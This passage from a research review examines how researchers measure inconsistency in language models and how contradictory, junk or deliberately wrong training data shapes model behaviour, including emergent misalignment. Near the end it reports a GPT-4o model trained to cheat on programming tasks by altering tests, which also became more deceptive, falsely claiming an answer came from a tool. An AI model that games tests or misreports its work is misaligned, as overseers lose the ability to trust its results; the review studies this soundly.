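The method has two further limits for models with conflicting training data. It measures bias against a known target, so it works for exam questions and unit tests but not for open-ended goals that nobody has written down. The researchers also believe that none of their tasks involved training towards the wrong objective. They say that such training could make bias the larger part of the error, and that coherent pursuit of badly chosen goals remains a problem. A model that learned from poisoned recipes is closer to that case than to the nuclear plant, so the prediction about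 accidents hardly applies to it.

The models are also out of date, having been among the best available in the summer of 2025. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 100 programming tasks with five runs each. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit on all five runs. Random grading can't explain much of this, because fixed checks decide the whole score on 90 of the tasks. The researchers chose difficult tasks, so the results show that reliable success on hard tasks is still rare. But the count doesn't distinguish consistent failures from occasional ones, because a model can also miss full credit by making the same mistake five times. The median number of steps agents took ranged from 33 to 166 depending on the model, and had little relation to their scores.

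The Hot Mess study is good evidence that errors vary more in longer attempts at tasks with a known answer, but weak evidence about whether future systems will pursue wrong goals.

### Rewording the question

Repeating an identical prompt tests only the randomness of sampling. Users phrase the same question in many ways, so researchers also compare answers across rewordings. In paraphrase tests from 2021, researchers gave earlier models such as BERT, which fills in missing words, several versions of a sentence about one fact and counted the pairs of versions that produced the same word. The agreement formula above also works here, with one answer per wording in place of repeated samples.

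Newer tests vary more than the wording. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) asked five small open models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions while the models played 41 personas, such as a biologist or a religious person. They used four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of presenting the question and three temperatures, which makes 48 settings. One of their measures compares the questions that a model gets right in every setting with those it gets right in at least one:

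I_Q = 1 − (number right in every setting) / (number right in at least one setting)

They calculate this for each persona and average the results. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was about 68% and typically differed by only one percentage point between two settings, so a tester who looked only at average accuracy would have called the model stable. Yet I_Q was 58%, meaning that of the questions the model answered correctly at least once, it answered fewer than half correctly every time.

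The figure sounds worse than it is, because a single failure in 48 settings removes a question from the numerator. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly in each setting, I_Q would still be about 91%. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing models over the same settings. Guerra-Solano and Li's other main result, which is easier to interpret, is that changing how they presented the question caused more instability than changing the temperature. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers repeatable only if the prompt stays the same.

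Rewording a question is supposed to preserve its meaning, so no paraphrase of a question about a road trip would mention fishing. This kind of test would therefore miss the effect of the poisoned recipes.

### Checking whether answers fit together

Some answers should constrain each other even though they respond to different questions. If a model gives a 70% chance that a bridge will close, it should give a 30% chance that it will stay open. In general,

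P(A) + P(not A) = 1

A tester can check this without knowing whether the bridge will close. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that seven current models passed simple checks like this almost everywhere, so he used a harder one, the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) × P(X | z)

Suppose a newspaper reports that the bridge will close, and the model has to judge from the paper's record whether it is careful or careless. The model says there is a 70% chance that the paper is careful. It gives the closure a 90% chance if the paper is careful and a 50% chance if it is careless. The overall chance should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. If the model says 85% when asked directly, its answers don't fit together. Potash asks for each number in a separate conversation, so that the model can't adjust one answer to match another, and measures the gap in log-odds:

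r = ln(0.85 / 0.15) − ln(0.78 / 0.22) ≈ 0.47

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, or less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had an average gap of 0.37. Gaps were close to zero when the prompt stated every probability and the task was plain arithmetic, and largest when the evidence was verbal and the claim combined several parts.

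Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, which separates instability from lasting contradiction. Gaps of +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 average out to zero, so the problem is noise. Gaps of +0.5, +0.4 and +0.6 don't, so the model contradicts itself however the tester phrases the question. With σ² for the average variance across wordings and r̄ for the average gap on each question, the size of the lasting part is

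persistent gap = √(average of r̄² − σ²/3)

The subtraction removes the noise that remains after averaging only three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but Gemini's persistent gap was 0.28, while GLM's was 0.11, which is within the margin of error of zero. Asking several times and averaging the answers should therefore reduce GLM's inconsistency, but would leave most of Gemini's.

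A model can pass these checks and still be wrong. If the newspaper can only be careful or careless, for example, a model that answers 50% to everything passes both perfectly. Still, larger gaps went with larger errors in all seven models, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash points out that part of this correlation is automatic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

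Potash's results also limit what we can conclude from the Hot Mess study. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200. But when he compared different wordings of the same question within one model, longer reasoning was not associated with larger gaps. Potash measured whether related answers fit together, while the Hot Mess study measured whether repeated attempts make the same errors. Both findings can be true, because longer reasoning may be associated with one kind of inconsistency and not the other.

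### What a model endorses and what it chooses

A model might rank honesty above loyalty in the abstract, but choose to lie to protect a friend when given a specific scenario. Researchers call the ranking a stated preference and the choice a revealed preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the two in 24 models, using 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and justice.

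To find the stated preferences, they asked each model to choose between pairs of values and ranked the values by how often each one won. For the revealed preferences, they used 3,000 written dilemmas in which each action favours some values over others, and ranked the values with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. They then compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

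where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

The result depended heavily on which answers the researchers allowed. When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, Llama-3.1-405B had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Mahajan and colleagues explain that these options filter out weak preferences, which look as firm as strong ones when models are forced to choose. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because so few firm choices remained.

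We should be careful with claims that a model's choices contradict its stated values, because the apparent gap may come from the questionnaire. The rankings leave out neutral answers, so a model that says "it depends" both in the abstract and in nearly every dilemma can score close to zero even though it has been perfectly consistent.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This didn't work reliably, and Claude models became less consistent. All these comparisons are limited because they infer revealed preferences from answers to written stories. A model that says it would report fraud might not do so when it has access to a real email account.

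### Keeping a character stable

Measuring consistency in role-play requires two measures, because a model that plays characters well should give steady answers within each role and different answers across roles. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer a moral questionnaire in character, with 30 questions each answered by a rating from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times for each of 100 personas, giving 30,000 answers per model.

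Within-persona robustness is

R = 1 / σ̄

where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the repeated ratings, averaged over all personas and questions. Susceptibility is

S = (1/|Q|) Σ_q τ_q

where |Q| is the number of questions and τ_q is the standard deviation, across personas, of the average ratings for question q. Suppose a soldier rates the importance of loyalty 4, 4, 4 and 4, and a hermit rates it 1, 2, 1 and 2. Their standard deviations are 0 and 0.58, so σ̄ is 0.29 and R is about 3.5. Their average ratings are 4 and 1.5, each 1.25 away from the midpoint, so S is 1.25.

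Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most robust model, with an R of about 108, so its repeated ratings typically varied by less than a hundredth of a point. The least robust models had an R of about 3.3. Susceptibility varied much less, with the highest score only 1.6 times the lowest. The developer's model family explained 96% of the variation in robustness (measured on a logarithmic scale), and Costa and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly determines robustness. That is plausible, but developers also use different pretraining data, so comparing families can't separate the two causes.

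Robustness also depends on temperature and becomes infinite as the temperature approaches zero. The researchers used 0.1. A model that splits 60 to 40 between two ratings at a temperature of 1 gives the more likely rating 98% of the time at 0.1, so an R measured at one temperature can't be compared with an R measured at the other. But when the researchers tested five OpenAI models across a range of temperatures, the models' robustness ranking didn't change, which suggests that comparisons at a single temperature are fair.

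Neither measure is enough by itself. A model that ignores the persona and always answers 3 has infinite robustness, and we can tell that it isn't playing any role only from its susceptibility, which is zero. A model that answers at random has low robustness, but so does one that plays an indecisive character accurately. Costa and Vicente later used both measures to look for persona collapse in models with harmful fine-tuning.

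### Which answers count as misaligned

Experiments on emergent misalignment need a rule for telling harmful answers from incoherent ones. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) describes the usual rule, taken from earlier work. A second model, GPT-4o, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

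Each score is an average of the ratings GPT-4o might give, weighted by their probability. If it assigns a 60% probability to a coherence rating of 40 and a 40% probability to a rating of 70, the score is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52. The answer passes the coherence test, even though the most likely rating, 40, would have failed it.

Without a coherence test, researchers could mistake a model they had broken for one that had turned harmful. For example, if a model answers a question about dinner with "knife the the window your guests", the word "knife" is not evidence of malice.

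But the rule also removes incoherent answers from the main misalignment rate. Suppose a model gives 400 answers, of which 60 are harmful and readable and none are garbled, so its misalignment rate is 15%. After further training, 20 of its 400 answers are harmful and readable and 100 are garbled. The rate falls to 5%, and the model appears to have improved even though it is much less usable. If the researchers also leave the garbled answers out of the total, the rate is 20 out of 300, or 6.7%, so readers need to know which total a paper uses.

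The coherence score also misses contradictions between answers, since it rates one answer at a time. Reporting the share of answers that fail the coherence test would at least reveal general damage, and it would require no new scoring because the researchers already have the scores.

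## Experiments with contradictory facts

In *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) give several reasons why text from the web contradicts itself. Some pages are wrong, some answers are a matter of opinion, and some answers were true when written but are now outdated. For example, a page from 2020 names Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister, while one from the end of 2022 names Rishi Sunak. They argue that pretraining raises the probability of every competing answer rather than just one, but their article is an overview and reports no experiment of its own.

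The theory of frequency matching predicts that a model will give each answer about as often as that answer appears in its training text. Yet chatbots usually get well-known facts right, even though the web contains plenty of errors about them. Right answers may be more common, or training may favour them in some other way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to write the training text themselves, so that they know how often each answer appears.

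### Does the right answer have an advantage?

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. The main collection had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong solution. In one version, the errors were random. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a wrong solution might contain a mistake in the last step and end with 2x + 11. In another version, all the wrong solutions to one type of problem followed the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets, which gives 2x + 5.

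The same program that wrote the errors can list every wrong solution it could have produced for a problem, 12 on average for random errors. Krestnikov uses this list to calculate

share = P(right) / (P(right) + Σ_i P(wrong_i))

Each problem appears once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copies these proportions scores 50%, however many wrong solutions are possible. A higher score means something other than frequency favors the right solution.

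| Parameters | Right solution's share, random errors | Right solution's share, one false rule | How often the right solution beats a single wrong one, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 46.7% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 48.3% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 48.1% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 49.3% | 87.4% |

With random errors, the right solution's share reached 59.0% in the largest of these models, and a separately generated collection gave 59.4% at the same size. So the right solution does have an advantage, but only of about nine percentage points. Against one consistent false rule it had none. (The figures for the false rule compare solutions of equal length, because shorter text gets a higher probability and the false solutions were slightly shorter.)

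The low shares in the smaller models are at least partly a side effect of the measure, so they do not by themselves show a preference for error. A small model gives some probability to wrong solutions it has never seen, and the measure counts all of them. When Krestnikov trained models on a related collection that contained no errors, the right solution's share was 99.7% with 86 million parameters but only 64.1% with 3.5 million.

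### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the effect

The last column of the table shows pair accuracy, which is how often a model gives the right solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. Earlier studies of contradictory data generally used this measure. By this measure, even the smallest model seems strongly biased toward correct solutions.

Suppose a model gives the right solution a probability of 50%. It has learned that errors are common but can't predict which error will occur, so it gives five wrong solutions 10% each. The right solution's share is 50%, so the model has no overall preference for the truth. But its pair accuracy is 100%, because the right solution is more likely than any single wrong one.

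The first version of the paper used pair accuracy to argue that training favours truth because truth is easier to compress. A single rule generates all the right answers, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one. The main evidence came from adding more false rules and choosing between them at random. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47.0% to 79.1%. When Krestnikov later calculated the share for the same models, it had barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

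A second test made a single false rule harder to compress by increasing the number of constants it stored from 1 to 64. If compression mattered, the right solution's share should have risen, but at 86 million parameters it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The current version of the paper withdraws the compression explanation, although its title still refers to it. The surviving results are more credible because they passed a test that the original argument failed, but they come from a single author.

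The second test also produced an exception. The false rule was perfectly consistent, with only one constant to store, yet the right solution's share was above 50% at every model size. The rule changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct, but Krestnikov has not tested why that would matter. Consistency protected errors in most of these experiments, but we can't assume it always will.

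### Errors that a model can predict

A more direct test of whether predictable errors do better than random ones used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers. In one collection, the program picked one at random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer could appear, a pattern that a model can learn. The digit did not indicate whether the answer given would be wrong.

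The right answer's share was 54% to 57% with random errors, 49% to 51% with one false rule, and 43% to 45% when the error depended on the digit. In that last case, the right answer still had a share of 64% to 72% when compared with only the wrong answer that the digit picked out. Its overall share was low because the models also gave probability to the other wrong answers, so the low share doesn't mean that the models had accepted the false pattern. Krestnikov can't tell whether the models had moved towards the false system or had just become less confident of the right answer.

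The predictability of the errors also affected what the models wrote. When the 86-million-parameter models always chose the most likely next token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of 500 test problems, and those trained with one false rule solved 35.5%. One reason could be that random errors are spread over many wrong answers, so each wrong answer can be less common than the correct one. Suppose 40% of documents correctly date the opening of a town bridge to 1911, and the other 60% are divided evenly among six wrong years. A model that has learned these proportions and always chooses the most likely token will answer 1911, even though most of the documents are wrong. If the other 60% all give 1924, it will answer 1924.

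It is unclear how far these results apply to the large models that people use. In a small synthetic collection, the researcher knows how often each claim appears and can list the alternatives, which is difficult with ordinary text. When Krestnikov randomly replaced names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, the result was uninterpretable because there were too many possible wrong paragraphs to list. A consistent replacement, such as "Japan" for every "France", leaves only one wrong version of each paragraph. The models gave the original a higher probability than this altered version only 46% to 49% of the time, so consistent errors did no worse in ordinary prose than in mathematics.

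But facts in real text also support each other. A document that gives the wrong year for the bridge may conflict with others about the mayor who opened it. In a side experiment, Krestnikov linked problems governed by a false rule to checks from other kinds of mathematics. Pair accuracy in the smallest models rose from 47.2% to 70.9%. Since only pair accuracy is available, the true effect may be smaller, but the result suggests that models learn an isolated false rule more easily than they would learn a false claim on the web.

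Model size also limits what the experiments can show. The right answer's advantage over random errors didn't grow between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, but these models were trained on less than half of the available text. In a model of similar size with an older design, the right answer had hardly any advantage. None of the models had post-training, which developers use partly to make answers more accurate. The experiments can therefore show that next-token training doesn't reliably favour truth over consistent error, but they can't be used to estimate how often a commercial chatbot will repeat such an error, and Krestnikov doesn't claim that they can.

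### Two biographies of the same person

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied the internals of models that had learned contradictory facts. They invented 2,000 people and wrote short Wikipedia-style biographies of them. Half the people had one biography, and the other half had two that disagreed about their university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. These university names are random letters, so the models couldn't have learned them during pretraining.

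The researchers continued pretraining four models with between one and four billion parameters (GPT2-XL, OPT-2.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B) on these biographies. They also trained a second copy of each model without the contradictory versions.

At a temperature of zero, the four models each gave the claim from the contradictory version for 486 to 503 of the 1,000 people with two biographies. Frequency matching predicts about 500, because the two claims were equally common in the training text.

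To see where in the model the conflict appears, Pham and colleagues used the logit lens. A language model processes text through layers, 48 in GPT2-XL, and turns the result of the last one into a prediction. The logit lens applies this final step to the results of earlier layers, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. In GPT2-XL, the copies with and without contradictory training became more certain at the same pace until layer 40. After that, the copy without contradictions became almost completely certain, while the other became less certain. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

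Pham and colleagues conclude that a model forms an answer in its early layers and that the contradiction affects it only near the final layers. They acknowledge that the logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers, which were never meant to produce predictions. The evidence is therefore stronger for the late rise in uncertainty than for the early answer.

The logit lens can't show whether a layer causes the answer, so the researchers also used activation patching, which involves copying the internal activity of one part of a model from one run into another and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose a model says that Cavalli attended Ohfgrgr. If copying one layer's activity from the model trained without contradictions changes the answer to Ukopnwm, that layer helps determine the answer.

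They applied this to attention, the part of each layer that carries information from one word to another. Replacing the attention activity in the most influential layer changed 21% of answers in GPT2-XL and 59% to 67% in the other models. The most influential layers were always among the last few. Targeting attention heads, the smaller units within these layers, was more effective. The best method ran each prompt twice and amplified the heads that supported the desired answer, which changed 84% to 99% of answers.

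Researchers can easily bring back the other answer, so contradictory training seems to leave both claims in the model and not cause general damage. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits retrieve each claim, and that the model gives whichever one the prompt activates more strongly. They looked for a single set of attention heads that handles contradictions about every person, but changing the heads that came up most often had only a modest effect. The search was fairly crude and left out the other main component of each layer, which earlier research has linked to factual recall.

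Contradictions about real subjects were much harder to control. Pham and colleagues tested these with *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a test set covering facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. They replaced the answers in some of its passages with false ones and continued pretraining on both versions. Replacing attention activity in the most influential layer changed only 14% to 43% of answers, and amplifying attention heads changed 48% to 78%.

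The researchers attribute this to pretraining, which had already exposed the models to these names an unknown number of times. They also found fewer heads that supported only one of the two claims. Different scoring may also explain part of the gap. The researchers counted an answer about an invented person as changed if its first token changed, but they compared whole names for the real subjects. Even these contradictions were partly artificial, because the researchers wrote the false versions themselves. A method that can choose between two planted biographies may therefore be much less useful for correcting what a model learned from the web.

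### Teaching a model wrong facts after right ones

In both of these studies, the two claims appeared together in the training text. Developers also train existing models on new text, which may contradict what the models already know. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such contradictions in a side experiment in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They altered 2,000 real facts about capitals, authors, mothers, universities and categories of things, replacing each correct answer with a wrong one, such as Paris for the capital of Germany. After training the model on the altered facts, they asked about each fact in ten different wordings.

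Before this training, the model had answered 30% of the questions correctly, so it had known about 600 of the facts.

| Answers after training on the altered facts | Share of the facts the model had known |
|---|---|
| Both the right answer and the altered one | 37.2% |
| Only the altered answer | 29.1% |
| Neither | 21.4% |
| Only the right answer | 12.2% |

The model gave the altered answer for about two thirds of these facts, but it also still gave the right answer for about half of them. In their tests of written answers, Wu and colleagues always had the model choose the most likely next token, so when it gave both answers to a question, the cause was the wording rather than chance. (A single reply might also have mentioned both, because they counted any reply that contained the answer.) We would expect this dependence on wording if the prompt determines which of two stored claims a model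 gives.

The cases where the model gave neither answer are harder to explain and may reflect general damage. In another test, Wu and colleagues trained the model on invented facts that contradicted nothing it knew. At the highest learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about unrelated facts fell from 71% to 41%. However, in similar training, the model's MMLU score fell during the first phase but recovered by the end. Training another copy on non-contradictory facts, with the same settings as the contradiction experiment, would show how much of the loss came from the contradictions.

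The model also gave the right answer to 7.1% of the questions it had previously got wrong, although the training had taught it a wrong answer to each. Wu and colleagues don't explain this. The training may have taught the model how to respond to questions of this kind, which brought out facts it already knew but hadn't been giving. If so, the original 30% underestimates what it knew. The experiment covers only one small model, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that most answers did not simply change from right to wrong.

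### What decides which claim wins

The frequency of a false rule in the training data has the clearest effect. Krestnikov's smallest model assigned one false rule a higher probability than the truth in 53% of pairs when the two were equally common. This rose to 72% when the false rule made up 60% of the examples, and to 90% when it made up 80%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

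Random errors have to be far more common than a single repeated error to do the same harm. In models with 86 million parameters, the right solution's share was still 36% when each problem had four different wrong solutions for every right one, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. So one false claim that many websites copy from each other should do more harm than the same number of unrelated mistakes. Developers would also find it harder to remove by looking for pages that disagree with each other.

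Writing style also seems to affect which claims models learn from conflicting data. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied this question, and Pham and colleagues summarise the result as a preference for formal, well-written text with fewer spelling mistakes. This could be compatible with the argument by Ye and colleagues that pretraining doesn't distinguish between competing answers, although the two appear to conflict. If test questions are themselves formal and correctly spelled, a model that has learned how different kinds of text continue would tend to complete them as formal text does. Style would then be a cue, and a badly spelled question might produce a different answer. A preference for good writing would make models more accurate when careful writers are also better informed, but it would also make them more likely to repeat well-edited falsehoods.

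Models can also respond to the apparent reliability of a source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers over that from individuals and social media, but the researchers could reverse this preference just by repeating the less credible source's claim. The prompts included both the conflicting claims and their sources, so the results are only indirect evidence about training. According to Ye and colleagues, pretraining typically doesn't account for a text's source or date.

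Marjanović and colleagues (2024) found that putting the right answer in the prompt, for example by having a chatbot look up a current document, worked less well when the model's own knowledge of a fact was contradictory. They also found more of these internal contradictions for facts that change than for facts with a single lasting answer. Newer models may make better use of documents. But if the result still holds, looking things up will help least with changing facts, such as the name of the prime minister, even though these most need updating.

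## Experiments that vary the amount of bad data

In a dose experiment, researchers train several copies of one model on equal amounts of text but vary the share that is bad. If the harm grows with that share, the training procedure alone can't explain it, because it was the same for every copy. The harm seldom grows in a straight line, though it would if models simply copied the proportions in their data, as frequency matching predicts.

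### Junk tweets and "brain rot"

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four chat models (Llama 3 8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 4B) on posts from Twitter, now X. They tried two definitions of junk. The first used only length and popularity. A junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while a control post had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. For the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by quality, counting clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about exotic holidays as junk. Its labels matched human judges' labels 76% of the time.

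Each collection held 1.22 million tokens, a tiny amount for pretraining, and each model made three passes through its collection. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 5,000 ordinary instructions and answers, so that a low score wouldn't just mean that the model had lost the ability to follow instructions.

Junk defined by engagement did more harm than junk defined by quality. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B trained on engagement-defined junk. ARC-Challenge consists of hard school science questions, and here the model was prompted to think step by step. RULER tests how well a model handles long texts, and the task shown requires picking out the most common words. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and a higher score means riskier answers. The original model had the same fine-tuning but was not trained on the tweets.

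| Share of junk | ARC-Challenge, with reasoning | RULER, common words | AdvBench risk | Psychopathy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.2 | 91.8 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 83.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 83.3 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 61.8 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 62.7 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 52.3 | 88.8 | 75.7 |

The first 20% of junk made almost no difference. Beyond that, the reasoning score fell faster as the share of junk rose, while most of the loss on common words came between 20% and 50%. When GPT-4o-mini defined the junk, the reasoning score dropped more abruptly. It was 77.6 with 80% junk, slightly above the control model's 76.6, but 67.7 with pure junk. Perhaps a little good text is enough to keep a model using an ability it already has.

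Llama 3 8B was also the most sensitive of the four models. It scored 14.9 points lower on ARC-Challenge after training on pure junk than after training on pure control tweets, compared with drops of 4.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.9 for Qwen3 4B. Xing and colleagues base their claim of an effect across models on the average difference between junk and control divided by the spread between models, but that spread is a rough estimate with only four models. They also report that a 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 5 points after training on junk, but they compare it only with the original model, so some of the loss may come from continued pretraining of any kind.

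Continued pretraining did considerable harm even without junk. Llama 3 8B lost 20 points on ARC-Challenge after training on junk, and 10.6 after training on the same amount of ordinary web text. The type of text mattered much more on RULER as a whole, where the original model's score of 93.9 fell to 90.3 after web text, 76.4 after randomly chosen tweets and 71.0 after junk. A developer who added tweets without selecting the viral ones would therefore still do most of the damage to the model's handling of long texts.

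The effect of a given percentage of junk also depends on how strongly training changes the model. At ten times the usual learning rate, the copy trained only on control tweets scored just 40.3 on RULER. At a tenth of the usual rate, the copy trained only on junk scored 87.6. The junk percentages in this experiment therefore can't serve as safety limits for models trained differently.

It's unclear what makes the junk harmful. Choosing tweets by popularity alone lowered Llama's ARC-Challenge score by 16.6 points, and choosing them by length alone lowered it by 10. The popularity result is odd, because the training text doesn't include how many likes a post received. Junk posts had about as varied a vocabulary as control posts and fewer duplicates, but they were angrier and more negative. Xing and colleagues treat such differences as possible causes but haven't tested them separately.

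### Skipped reasoning and incomplete recovery

Many of the wrong answers on ARC-Challenge came from what Xing and colleagues call thought-skipping. The model answered without any reasoning, reasoned without a plan, or made a plan but left out steps. For example, it might plan to list the candidate elements and compare their weights, then name two and pick one without comparing them. The junk-trained Llama got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong, and GPT-4o-mini classified about 75% of these errors as having no reasoning (another count in the paper gives 84%). A model trained on short tweets of any popularity made 402 errors, and 30% of those had no reasoning.

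This could be a habit instead of a lost ability. Tweets rarely include step-by-step reasoning, so a model recently trained on thousands of them may answer briefly because they were brief. The scores suggest a mixture of the two. Without a prompt to reason, the control model scored 46.2 and the junk model 41.6. The prompt raised the control model's score by 25.9 points but the junk model's by only 15.6, which widened the gap from 4.6 points to 14.9. Skipped reasoning could explain the widening, but it can't explain the 4.6-point gap that existed without the prompt.

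The researchers tried to reduce thought-skipping by giving the model a critique of each answer and asking for a new one. When the model wrote the critiques itself, it made more errors than before. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, thought-skipping fell to about its original rate after six rounds, and accuracy improved. Xing and colleagues infer that the model had declined internally and could no longer recognize its own mistakes. They may be right, but GPT-4o-mini also pointed out errors of fact and logic, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge of science.

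Further training didn't fully repair the model either. The researchers increased the instruction data from 5,000 examples to 50,000, or 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data. The best repaired models still did worse than the original by 17.3 points on ARC-Challenge, 9 on RULER and 17.4 on AdvBench. Continued pretraining on clean web text or control tweets helped less than the instruction data.

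Xing and colleagues conclude that the model has "deeply internalized" the damage. But clean web text lowered the score of an undamaged Llama by 10.6 points, so it was unlikely to repair a damaged one. A fairer test would be to give the model trained on control tweets the same 50,000 examples and see whether it caught up with the original. If it also fell short, junk could have caused only part of the remaining gap.

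### What the psychopathy score measures

The psychopathy scores in the table don't rise consistently with the dose of junk. Training on control tweets alone raised Llama's score from 2.2 to 39.7, and training on pure junk raised it about twice as much. The half-and-half mixture gave the lowest score of any trained copy of Llama. The other models don't show a common pattern. Qwen2.5 7B stayed below 3 throughout, while Qwen3 4B started at 21.5 and fell below 3 after every mixture, including pure junk. Only the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, had scores that rose steadily with the dose, from 4.4 with control tweets alone to 12.2 with pure junk, compared with 9.5 before training.

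The scores come from TRAIT, a multiple-choice test in which the model reads about a situation and chooses what to do. Xing and colleagues defend the test because it records decisions instead of self-descriptions, which a model can make up, and because its creators found it robust to changes in the prompt. Recording decisions is better than asking a model whether it is talkative, but the decisions are still answers to written questions.

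Random answering could explain at most part of the rise in Llama's psychopathy score. If half the options on such a test are ruthless, a model that picks at random will score 50, far above Llama's original 2.2. But Llama scored well above 50 after training on pure junk, and its conscientiousness score stayed between 89 and 91 at every dose, so its answers to the psychopathy questions changed systematically.

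It is unclear whether the change amounts to a worse character. When the share of junk rose from 20% to 50%, Llama's answers to harmful requests became much riskier, but its psychopathy score fell by 10 points. If both tests measured the same bad character, both results should have worsened. Repeating the training at each share of junk with different random seeds would show how much of this variation is due to chance.

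### How much wrong advice it takes

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used deliberately wrong answers rather than the merely trivial text of the brain-rot study. It is the full paper behind OpenAI's summary of its emergent misalignment research. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of wrong answers, then asked it 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

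Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the training examples contained subtly wrong health advice, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the examples to have the same effect. This difference may have little to do with medicine or programming themselves. Even when all the code examples were insecure, they produced less misalignment than bad advice did, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the different way they generated the code data. They also note that models trained on code tend to answer unrelated questions with more code, which the grader doesn't count as misaligned.

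Models trained on subtly wrong advice showed slightly more misalignment than models trained on obviously wrong advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. But grading affected this comparison too, because the models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, which the grader marked as incoherent.

Wang and colleagues warn against treating shares of bad data below 25% as safe, since much smaller shares changed models' behaviour in earlier research on deliberate poisoning.

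They found an earlier sign inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features, with 64 active for each token. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after training on wrong advice, then artificially strengthened the top 1,000 one at a time to see which caused misalignment. The most effective was the feature linked to morally questionable characters, which the paper calls the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other leading features related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

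The toxic persona feature separated all the aligned models from all the misaligned ones in the main experiments. In the mixtures, its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Harmful answers may have been too rare for the test to catch, or the test questions may have lacked a cue needed to trigger them. The feature's activity may also be able to rise a little without affecting any answers.

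Another result suggests that the early rise in the toxic persona feature can reflect a problem that the misalignment questions miss. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks, for example by altering the tests that check the code. The model scored 0% on the misalignment questions, but the feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. The cheating model was also more deceptive in separate tests, for example claiming that an answer came from a tool it couldn't use. To rely on the feature as a warning, a developer would still need to know how often its activity rises when no harm follows.

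### Human errors and garbled answers

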